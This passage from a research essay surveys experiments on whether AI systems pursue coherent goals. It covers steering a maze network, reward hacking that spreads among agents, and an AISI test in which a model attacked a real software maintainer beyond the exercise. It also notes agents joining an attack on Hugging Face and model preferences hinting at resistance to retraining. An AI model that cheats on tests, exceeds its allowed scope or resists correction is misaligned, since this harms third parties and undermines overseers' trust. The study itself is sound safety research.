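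The team put the cheese in other places and collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71% of them. In others it headed for the corner instead. The team could predict which it would do with 82% accuracy from three distances in each maze.

One of these distances was the straight line from the fork to the cheese. Among mazes with equally long walks to the cheese, the network was more likely to go for the cheese when this distance was short. An agent that weighed cheese against effort would have no reason to care about straight-line distance, because a wall can turn a short straight line into a long walk. The network behaved more like a person who eats food because it is in view.

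The team then looked for the causes inside the network. About halfway through, its activity consists of 128 small grids of numbers, each roughly a map of the maze, and in 11 of them the high values followed the cheese. When the team replaced these 11 grids with ones from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising a single number out of the 32,768 in all 128 grids often sent the network to the matching part of the maze, though some parts could not be targeted this way.

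In another experiment, the team recorded the network's activity in the same maze with and without cheese, and subtracted the difference while the network ran. The network then often ignored the cheese and carried on towards the corner. Adding a similar difference for the corner strengthened the corner's pull, and the two edits worked together without interfering. But adding the cheese difference did not make the network seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference did not weaken the corner's pull.

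These edits suggest that the two pulls have partly separate causes. But Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. The edit may therefore have changed the network's behaviour by removing information about where the cheese was, while leaving the pull towards cheese intact.

The network also differs greatly from a language model. It had 3.5 million parameters, saw only pictures of mazes, and learned from a single kind of reward. A language model first learns from a vast amount of human text, and must work out its task from each prompt. The maze experiments show that reinforcement can leave one network with two pulls that depend on context, at least when training never forces it to choose between them. They can't show that the same happens in a model that has learned from human writing. The maze network also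 can't express judgments, so nobody could check whether its actions matched them.

### Characters and layers in language models

A language model can write as many different people, so its characters are an obvious place to look for competing tendencies. Kim, Lai and colleagues note in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) that earlier researchers found that traits such as personality and cultural outlook correspond to directions in a model's internal activity. A direction here is a pattern of change across many internal values. Researchers can strengthen a trait by adding its pattern while the model runs, or weaken it by subtracting the pattern, much as Turner's team did with the cheese.

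In *The Pando Problem*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit divides a language model into three layers. The surface layer is a set of near-automatic responses to particular triggers. The character layer is a stable personality that makes some responses more likely than others. The predictive ground, beneath both, is the text-prediction machinery the model acquired from its training data. Kulveit holds that the layers usually agree but can conflict. For example, a model's predictive ground might be able to do two-digit arithmetic while its character "believes" it is bad at mathematics and always gets the answer wrong.

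This account makes it harder to say whether coherence is a property of the model or of the characters it produces. Kulveit imagines a model that can produce both a polite assistant called Claude and a sneaky character called Fraud. Each character could be perfectly consistent, yet the model would do opposite things depending on which one the prompt brought out. Kulveit therefore warns that people who think of a model as a human individual will overestimate how stable its goals are.

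He warns that they may also underestimate how well separate copies can work together. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes an incident in which roughly 700 AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some risked their own chance of success to help the rest, and one reasoned that this sacrifice was rational because its own utility might already be near zero. The choice seems to make more sense if the whole group is one agent than if each run is a separate agent with its own goal.

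Kulveit offers the layers as an aid to intuition, without experimental support. Work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues provides some. They studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Models that learned to cheat on coding tests during training went on to misbehave in other ways. Adding a line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable prevented the other misbehaviour. The researchers suggest, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), that models learn from human text that cheating and other bad behaviour go together. If so, a model that cheats learns to be a bad character only if the cheating is against the rules.

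This is some evidence against the simplest version of shard theory, in which reward only strengthens a drive to do whatever earned it. A shard theorist could reply that the extra line changed the model's thoughts just before it cheated, and so changed what the reward strengthened. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found more direct evidence that behaviour depends on context, since after ordinary safety training, the models that had learned to cheat behaved well in chat but could still misbehave when they worked as agents.

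### Models that argue with themselves

Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before they answer, and it often reads like an argument. Kim and colleagues compared the reasoning of two such models with that of ordinary chat models on 8,262 problems, using another AI model to identify questions, changes of viewpoint and disagreements in the text. Allowing for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 34.5 percentage points more likely than that of the chat model DeepSeek-V3 to contain questions followed by answers, and 21.3 points more likely to contain a change of viewpoint.

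The AI judge also divided the reasoning into voices. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", the judge found seven voices in its reasoning. One proposed new wordings, and another objected that "deep-seated" added an idea that wasn't in the original. To check the judge, the researchers gave it transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned the words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. The judge can therefore separate real people reasonably well, but this test doesn't show that the voices in a model's reasoning have separate causes.

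Kim and colleagues then trained a small model on a number puzzle to see where the arguing comes from. The reward was

0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × correct format

and nothing in it favoured dialogue. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and the model asked itself more questions and disagreed with itself more often. By step 120 the judge could identify two characters, which referred to themselves as "we". One was methodical and the other preferred trial and error.

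The dialogue also seems to help. The researchers found an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it in another model. That model's accuracy on the puzzle rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and its reasoning contained more back-and-forth argument. This is better evidence than the judge's labels because the researchers intervened inside the model and observed the effect.

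In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) stress that nobody trained these models to hold internal debates, and they expect advanced intelligence to resemble a society more than a single mind. But the small model had already learned from human writing, which is full of arguments, so the later training may have selected a useful style that the model could already produce.

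More importantly, the reward gave all the voices the same goal, finding the right answer, and they disagree about how to reach it. The woman with the alarm would still be in conflict if she knew everything about running and sleep, but two voices working on a number puzzle have nothing left to disagree about once one finds the solution. After about step 160 in the training experiment, the model learned to reach answers with fewer changes of viewpoint.

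In a demonstration by Kulveit, a person holds a toothpick in each hand and makes the hands fence with each other. A real fight is hard because whatever controls one hand knows what the other is about to do, but staging a fight is easy. The demonstration also applies to voices in a single train of thought, since they share all their information too. Kim and colleagues take no side on whether a reasoning model simulates a group of people or a single mind that simulates a discussion.

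### Cheating that spreads between agents

Stronger evidence of dependence on context comes from agents that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions told agents not to bypass the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if its code passed the faulty test.

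Agents that worked alone rarely cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted, labelled to show whether the system had accepted it. The table gives results from several experiments, all with the same OpenAI model.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No work by teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
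| The same kind of cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The rule against cheating was the same throughout, so this behaviour shifts with something that ought not to matter. But the agent may take a teammate's accepted cheat as a sign that the people in charge permit cheating, or may simply learn from it how to cheat.

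Vaid found evidence for both. Among agents that had seen no cheat, 30 of 68 cheated when a sentence told them that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence. That must be an effect of apparent permission, since nobody had shown them a method. But about a third of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that the reviewer had nearly always rejected, which is hard to interpret as permission. Vaid also measured internal activity in a small open model, on a scale where 0 was its state when working alone and 1 was its state when told that cheating was allowed. Seeing a cheat labelled as accepted moved it to 0.49, and seeing the same cheat without a label moved it to 0.35.

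The tendency to cheat lasted as long as the conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the record for their first problem, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its record had been empty. The experiments didn't change the models themselves, so the agents had acquired no new drive, and the text in the conversation brought out a tendency they already had.

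Not every model has this tendency. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid adds that another team found an earlier Claude model copying teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

Outside controlled experiments, it is harder to know whether agents influence each other. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, agents that browsed a shared library for good proofs found fraudulent ones that the system had accepted. All 100 agents ran on the same model, so the 14 that cheated must have done so because of their assigned personas, what they had seen, or chance. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that, in another incident, the agents that found a message board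 about cheating were probably already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoided this problem in most of the experiments by planting the first cheat and deciding which agents would see it.

### A model that attacked what it called harmful to attack

The nearest thing to akrasia in an AI model comes from an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and without Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model's actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organizations. In the worst of these runs, it attacked a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test.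 According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the attack caused no real-world harm.

During the attack, the model described the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether that belief explained the attack. They recreated the situation in a simulation, starting just before the attack, and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

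After about four such additions, most of the model's answers described the attack as harmful to a real person and outside the exercise. But when it continued with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with sixteen additions. Five of the six other models in the comparison also frequently attacked in situations where their answers described the attack as harmful to real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question, since the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

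The model's judgment that it shouldn't attack and its attack came from different prompts, so this may not be akrasia like that of the woman with the alarm. An akratic person acts against a judgment they hold at the time, but a judgment the model gives only when asked may not affect what it does. It is as if the experimenters had made two copies of the woman at six in the morning, asked one whether she ought to go running, and watched the other turn off the alarm. The second copy might never have considered the question.

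The models' written reasoning supports this doubt. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any reasoning about harm to real people. Written reasoning can omit what caused an action, so a model may have represented the harm internally without writing about it. Still, most of these runs contain no sign of a conflict when the model acted.

When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, its mistakes favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, such as treating evidence that fits a human maintainer equally well as proof of a simulated one, and all fifteen supported that conclusion. Careless errors would probably have supported both conclusions. The researchers think the model may have engaged in motivated reasoning, in which a wish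 to continue shapes the conclusion that it is safe to continue. People do this too. Henden's drinker lets a craving turn his attention away from a principle, rather than struggling against the principle.

Anthropic says that in a group of related incidents, Claude reasoned in a biased way, disregarding or misreading evidence that it was on the real internet, and pursued a task recklessly. On that description, Claude had one dominant aim and judged the facts poorly, with no second aim that was overridden.

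The Hugging Face incident comes closer to akrasia, because judgment and action occurred in the same run. Axios reports that the agents could often tell that attacks on real companies were outside their task, and that most of them continued anyway. But an agent can recognize that an act is outside its task without judging it worse, all things considered, than the alternatives. In Davidson's terms, it could hold that the rules count against the attack and never reach the unconditional judgment that it shouldn't attack.

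### Many drives, one instruction, or a character

Shard theory can easily explain the results of both studies. It would say that a drive to finish the task is strong in the middle of a long piece of work, and a drive to avoid harm is strong when someone asks about harm. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that the model's safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

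Another possibility is that the models have a single drive, to do what their instructions seem to require, and that the situation affects how they interpret those instructions. Most of Vaid's results fit this. A model might take a system that accepts a cheat as evidence that the people in charge want the test passed by any means, and a line about an audit as evidence that they don't. In the AISI study, sixteen additions about a real person on the real internet never stopped Mythos 5 from attacking, but when the researchers also added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. The direct prohibition had much more effect than the evidence of harm, as one would expect if the model's main drive is to follow its instructions. However, this explanation doesn't easily account for those three attacks, or for the agents that copied rejected cheats despite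 a written rule.

The models may also be imitating a character. Vaid points out that people break rules more readily after seeing others get away with it. A model trained on human text could do the same because the people in the text do. This would explain why the tendency to cheat lasted through a conversation but mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over, since a new conversation restarts the character. It also fits MacDiarmid's finding that permission changes what a model learns from cheating. However, almost any behaviour would suit some character, so this explanation, like Shah's utility function, can fit anything unless someone specifies the character beforehand.

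The maze experiments suggest a way to decide between these explanations. Researchers could look for the internal causes of a model's persistence with a task and of its reluctance to do harm, weaken one, and see whether the other then controls the model's behaviour. If the model has only one drive, to follow instructions, then changing how it interprets them should change both tendencies. Vaid's measurement of apparent permission is a step in this direction, but it detected a signal without altering it. The AISI team changed what the model knew but did not intervene on its internal activity.

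The explanations lead to different forecasts. A model with many drives might keep its conflicts as it became more capable, as DragonGod expects. A model that only tries to follow instructions would become more consistent as it got better at working out what people want. It would still lack strong coherence, because its goals would include obeying and not only the resulting state of the world. If models imitate characters, their consistency depends on which character the developers train and how stable that character is.

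Claude Opus 5.5 is the most consistent model in both studies. It never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it produced no attacks for the AISI team to analyse. But Järviniemi and colleagues think it may have behaved well in their test partly because it suspected that someone was testing its alignment, a suspicion that appears in its reasoning more often than in earlier models'. If so, its behaviour also depends on context, and a test it recognizes can't show what it would do elsewhere.

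## Experiments on the preferences of language models

Language models can state which of two things they would prefer, so researchers can give them the kind of choice experiment that economists give to people. Researchers can also ask a model the same question twenty times without it remembering its earlier answers, which is impossible with a person. Since 2025, several teams have used such experiments to test whether a model's choices fit a single utility function. They have reached different conclusions, largely because they asked in different ways.

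### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested the preferences of 23 language models of very different sizes. They assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed a model two of these, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer with only "A" or "B". They repeated each question, and presented the options in both orders because some models favour whichever comes first.

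A model's answers to the same question can vary, so no simple ranking would fit them all. The team used a method from psychology in which every outcome has a mean utility μ and a spread σ. Each time the model compares two outcomes, it behaves as if it drew a utility for each from a bell curve with that mean and spread, then picked the outcome with the higher draw. The probability that it picks A over B is

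P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's and both spreads are 1, the model picks A with probability Φ(1/√2), or about 76%. If the means are 3 apart, it picks A about 98% of the time, and if they are equal, half the time. The researchers find the means and spreads that best match the model's answers, then check how well these predict comparisons they left out.

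The fitted utilities generally predicted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes produced circular choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. Mazeika and colleagues then asked open questions, such as which painting in a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

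These results agree with the forecast that more capable systems will be more coherent. But part of the trend may arise because more capable models understand the descriptions better. A small model that misreads some of the descriptions will give inconsistent answers even if its preferences are coherent, just as inattentive people do in surveys.

Another result from the same experiments is evidence against strong coherence. The team offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of one to sixty months. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential curve fitted them badly. The more capable the model, the better the hyperbola fitted. People whose valuations follow a hyperbola reverse their choices as a reward approaches, like the woman with the alarm. The models would do the same only if they restarted the curve at each new date, and the team did not test whether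 they do.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found similar regularity in a narrower setting. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. Each model had to answer with a single letter. For models whose inner workings are public, the researchers read the probability of each letter directly. For the others, they mostly estimated it from repeated answers.

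Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts. Buchanan and Foster also tested for circular preferences by checking whether a model that ranked the first of three portfolios above the second, and the second above the third, also ranked the first above the third. Eleven of the models did so at least 95% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 86% of the time.

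The researchers also fitted a utility function to each model's choices:

utility = return − β × (standard deviation² + return²)

A positive β means that the model dislikes risk. All twelve models had a positive β, but its size varied almost fourfold. Suppose one portfolio has a 6% return and a standard deviation of 10, and another has a 12% return and a standard deviation of 30. For the model with the lowest β, 0.0031, the utilities are about 5.6 and 8.8, so it prefers the riskier portfolio. For the model with the highest β, 0.0114, they are about 4.5 and 0.1, so it prefers the safer one. Each model therefore behaves much like an investor with a stable attitude to risk, at least when it chooses between two portfolios and the researchers average over the order in which the portfolios appear.

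### What a forced choice hides

A model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't indicate that it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might leave some pairs unranked, but their prompt gave models no way to do so. They used how decisively a model chose as a rough measure of completeness. Buchanan and Foster also report a completeness score, but it measures only the probability that the model answers with one of the permitted letters, so a model that always answered "A" would score 1 even if it had no preferences. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.76 because it gave about a quarter of its probability to other text.

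When two outcomes are difficult to compare, some models choose the same letter even after the experimenters swap the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, because the utilities they estimate fit the data better when they count such answers as an even split. But a model with incomplete preferences could answer in the same way. To distinguish indifference from incomplete preferences, experimenters would need to improve one option slightly, as in the sweetening test.

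The spreads in the formula can also hide a missing preference. Suppose a model always prefers a kayak with a paddle to the same kayak without one, but chooses at random between a horse and either kayak. In the formula, the plain kayak could have a mean of 0 and the kayak with a paddle a mean of 0.5, each with a spread of 0.1, while the horse has a mean of 0.25 and a spread of 3. The formula then predicts that the model will choose the kayak with a paddle over the plain one more than 99.9% of the time, and the horse over either kayak about half the time. So the formula, which assumes complete preferences, can almost exactly reproduce the choices of an agent whose preferences are incomplete.

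The formula stops fitting only if the experimenters also improve the horse. If a saddle adds 0.5 to the horse's mean and leaves its spread at 3, the formula predicts that the agent will choose the horse with a saddle over the plain horse only 55% of the time. But an agent that can't compare horses with kayaks would still choose the horse with a saddle every time. To detect a missing preference, researchers therefore need slightly better versions of both options.

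Letting models decline to choose changes the results considerably. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) asked 24 models to compare sixteen values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer that the two were equal or that it depended. Depending on the model, 48–100% of answers were one of these two. The paper also compared each model's ranking of the values with its forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For most models, the match improved when the ranking left out comparisons in which the model had declined to choose. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Forced answers about values therefore seem to mix real preferences with arbitrary picks.

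However, a model that answers "It depends" may still have a preference. That is a sensible answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, because the question gives no details of the situation. Developers may also have trained their models not to take sides. Even when the dilemmas were detailed, some small Mistral models declined to choose nearly every time the team let them, while Llama models mostly still chose. Since the models faced the same dilemmas, this difference suggests that some of the neutrality comes from how models habitually answer.

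### Making one option better by degrees

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, came closer to a sweetening test. For each of 100 statements from the list in *Utility Engineering*, they wrote three worse versions and three better ones, making a ladder of seven with the original in the middle. A ladder might describe a recession that gets milder at every step. They compared each version with 30 fixed statements, twenty times each.

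A model with coherent preferences should choose the ladder statement at least as often when the statement improves. For example, a set of seven versions, ordered from worst to best, would fail this test if they won 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90% of the time against the same rival, because the fifth version wins slightly less often than the fourth. On average, 59.5% of the sets passed across sixteen configurations, some of which were the same model with and without written reasoning. The lowest pass rate, 10%, came from a model trained only to predict text, and the highest, 80%, came from Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

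When the models compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97% of the time, so they could tell which versions were better. Ajayi and colleagues therefore interpret the failures as circular preferences. A model picks the fourth version over its rival and the fifth over the fourth, but picks the rival over the fifth.

Incomplete preferences would explain the same pattern. Someone who can't compare the wedding album with the Fabergé egg, with or without the extra dollar, may pick either when they have to choose. Their preferences aren't circular, because they never preferred the egg to the album.

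Ajayi and colleagues observe that models usually gave the same answer every time they saw the same pair. But a model with a very weak preference, or none, may also answer this consistently, because the researchers had set the models to give their most probable answer instead of sampling one at random according to its probability. For example, a model that leans towards a statement by 51% to 49% will choose it almost every time. If the probability of that answer drops to 49% when the statement improves, the statement's win rate can fall from nearly 100% to nearly zero.

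The scores also depend on how steeply the curves rise. A model that always chooses the ladder statement, however bad, gets a perfect score because its win rate never falls. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score but the smallest share of sets with a clear upward trend, at 58%. The text-prediction model had such a trend in 87% of its sets and still failed nine times in ten. Insensitivity to the ladder can therefore raise a model's score, and small dips can lower it.

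Six models in the experiment answered both with and without reasoning. The table gives the percentage of sets that passed.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. Their results within the GPT-5.4 family support this, since the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it, and the middle-sized model scored best both with and without reasoning. Outside that family, however, reasoning made little difference to two models and made GLM-4.5 worse. The size comparison is also hard to interpret because, as the researchers note, developers often train small models to copy larger ones. A small model may then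 inherit some of the larger one's consistency.

Consistency also varied with the subject. With reasoning, models passed 89% of the time on statements about life and species but only 39% of the time on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from. That would be a plausible source of lasting conflict in an AI, but the scores come from only four ladders on life and species and three on personal freedom.

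### Do these preferences affect what models do?

A ranking of outcomes matters most if the model acts on it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first fitted utilities for seven models using the method of Mazeika's team. The outcomes were either political policies or lives saved among various animals and people of various nationalities and religions. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

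The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for an imaginary competition. The instructions said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Each comparison used two sets of instructions that differed only in the outcome. One outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the quality of the two texts without knowing which outcome each text would support.

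The judges preferred the text written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. The table shows the results of other changes the researchers made to the instructions.

| Change to the instructions | Share of comparisons won by the text with the change |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal for effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the description of the writer | 61.2% |
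| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The models could have written better, since their essays improved when they were urged to try harder. The result did not change when the preferred outcome was much higher in the model's ranking, or when models could reason before writing. Even with the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives, they wrote no better than in a competition with no stated consequence.

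A utility maximizer with these rankings should have made the extra effort if it believed that better writing would save lives. The models may not have believed this, because nothing in the situation suggested that a real sponsor existed. They did write worse when the stated outcome was harmful, so they weren't ignoring the consequences altogether. But safety training may have taught them to respond this way to any mention of harm, without weighing how likely the harm was.

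In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made the consequence of choosing more immediate by having twenty models choose between two tasks and start the one they chose. In one experiment, the two tasks were a shorter and a longer version of the same job. Some jobs were tedious, such as converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs than for creative ones, even when both required the same amount of text. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models.

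In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. After controlling for the other features the team had labelled, the odds of choosing a question were about six times lower when this risk was high. The models strongly preferred questions that invited the kind of reflective essay they tend to write when given a free choice of topic. Wang and colleagues doubt that developers deliberately trained these preferences, since a company selling an assistant has no reason to want it to avoid dull work.

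More capable models chose more consistently between questions. The correlation between a model's capability score and how often its choices formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, was −0.67. More capable models also had stronger preferences, with a correlation of 0.51. Some of the link between capability and consistency came from less capable models favouring an option because of its position. Excluding models with a strong position bias weakened the correlation for questions slightly, to −0.60. In the third experiment, where models chose between professional tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance.

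These findings are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's, because choosing a task is different from working hard at it. A copywriter may prefer one charity to another and still write equally well for both. Zhou and Ackerman also mention earlier experiments by Katarina Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

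### Why the studies reach different conclusions

In *Utility Engineering* and *Incoherent Values?*, the models only had to give an answer, whereas Wang's models had to carry out their choice. A model's answers to questions about world poverty may be well ordered without influencing anything else it does. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) supports this distinction, reporting that preferences estimated from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

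The teams also tested consistency over different ranges of cases. *Utility Engineering* fits a separate mean and spread to each of its 500 outcomes, for 1,000 parameters in all. These parameters can be used to predict new comparisons between the listed outcomes, but not comparisons involving other outcomes. A ladder tests whether preferences extend to slightly better and worse versions of a familiar outcome. A model could therefore make few circular choices among the original outcomes and still fail on the ladders.

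Averaging over the order in which options are presented hides some inconsistencies that a trader could exploit. Suppose a model has no preference between three pizzas but nearly always picks whichever option comes second, even if it costs a cent more. An experimenter who averages over both orders will conclude that the model is close to indifferent. But a trader can always list the model's current pizza first and a different one second, and charge a cent each time the model switches. Mazeika and colleagues average over the order to reduce the effect of position, and Buchanan and Foster do the same before testing for circular choices. Wang and colleagues leave position bias in when they count circular choices, because they consider such choices incoherent whatever the cause.

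Averaging a model's choices is better for finding out what it tends to favour, but single choices matter more for finding out whether it will avoid dominated strategies, because an agent acts on each choice it makes. Unlike the professor who meets her student in different places, a model has no good reason to change its choice when someone swaps the letters that label the options.

### One utility function, contextual drives or instructions

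Several of these results fit a single utility function fairly well, including the rarity of circular choices, consistent risk aversion, and the preference for portfolios that are better on every count. The aversion to tedium fits too, since a utility function can assign a lower value to dull work. But most of this evidence comes from testing one kind of choice at a time with the surrounding text held fixed, while strong coherence requires the same function to apply in every situation.

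Changing the set of options also affects how strongly models favour one option over another. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both others on return and risk, and measured how much this changed the odds of a model choosing one of the original two over the other. A comparison scores 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they triple or fall to a third. Average scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. Models' rankings were more stable than these scores suggest, and the researchers expect the instability to change choices mainly when two options are almost equal. But adding a portfolio that a model had no reason to want would not have changed the odds if the model's utilities were fixed and the randomness in its choices stayed the same.

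Contextual drives would explain why a model's ranking of outcomes governs its answers to direct questions but has no detectable influence on its essays. The drive to favour one outcome might be active only when someone asks the model to compare outcomes. But Zhou and Ackerman's other results fit an explanation based on instructions at least as well, because asking for effort improved the writing much more than offering an outcome the model had ranked highly did. The bias towards the first or second option supports neither explanation, since a model that picks "A" whatever it stands for isn't pursuing a goal.

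Developers can change these preferences, whatever produces them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated panel of citizens, and its agreement with the panel on new questions rose from 73% to 91%. Buchanan and Foster trained the same Llama model to have particular attitudes to risk. These results support the argument that AI systems will keep only the inconsistencies that their developers fail to notice or don't mind. However, Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. These were stated preferences, so they are weak evidence that a model would resist retraining, but they resemble DragonGod's refusal of the pill.

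### How to look for vetoes

None of these experiments could detect a committee with vetoes. The sign of such a committee is that it refuses to trade what it has, as Wentworth's pizza agent does, but the models in these experiments had nothing to trade. An experimenter could look for such refusals by assigning a model a task and telling it that it may either keep that task or swap it for another.

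An experimenter could take tasks from Wang's method and, because models are averse to tedium, offer less tedious work as a small bonus. Every model would get some temperatures to convert as well as its main task, and could have a few conversions removed if it swapped its main task for another. Suppose a model chooses tasks A and B about equally often when it has been assigned neither. The table shows what three kinds of agent would do, assuming they all want the bonus but it is too small to overcome a veto.

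| The offer | One utility function | Committee with vetoes | Contextual drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A and get the bonus | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Swap A for B and get the bonus | Accepts | Refuses | Depends on the context |
| Swap B for A and get the bonus | Accepts | Refuses | Depends on the context |
| Swap back later for a small penalty | Refuses | Refuses | May accept if the context has changed |

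The test also works if the model prefers one task. Let p be the probability that it swaps A for B plus the bonus, and q the probability that it swaps B for A plus the bonus. Suppose the bonus adds an amount b to the mean utility of either task and leaves the spreads unchanged. With s = √(σ_A² + σ_B²), the formula from *Utility Engineering* gives

p = Φ((μ_B − μ_A + b)/s) and q = Φ((μ_A − μ_B + b)/s)

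Without a bonus, p and q would add up to 1. A positive bonus raises both, so their sum must exceed 1, however much the model prefers A. If a model accepts 10% of swaps in one direction and 15% in the other, the sum is 0.25, and no utilities of this kind can explain those rates. Increasing the bonus until the model accepts would also measure how strong each veto is.

A general reluctance to change tasks would also produce a low sum. For example, a model might stick to its assigned task because it treats the assignment as an instruction. The experimenter could test for this by offering a third task that contains everything the model seems to like about both A and B, like the pizza with both toppings. A committee should accept this swap without a bonus, whereas a model that sticks to its assignment should still refuse. Varying the conversation beforehand would help to distinguish vetoes from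 contextual drives, since a committee with fixed members should refuse to swap A for B or B for A whatever the topic.

The nearest existing experiment tested models' judgments about people. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items and what payment would make the person indifferent to exchanging one for another. If someone would pay $12 for a mug and $5 for a pen, a payment of $7 should compensate them for exchanging the mug for the pen. The models' estimates did not fit a single utility function. A committee that demanded extra compensation for any exchange could produce this mismatch, but so could a model that estimates prices badly.

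If the swap test did find vetoes, a further stage could test Wentworth and Lorell's prediction that the committee's members will make a deal. Before assigning the first task, the experimenter would tell the model which swaps might come up and how likely each one was, and let it commit to a policy. The offers would need to be like those to John and David, so that giving up some vetoes would make both members better off on average. A model that refused the individual swaps but committed in advance to accepting them would behave as Wentworth and Lorell expect. If more capable models understood the odds and still turned down the policy, their conflicts would look more like the lasting kind that the argument from human conflict depends on.

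## Measurements of AI errors and of persistence on long tasks

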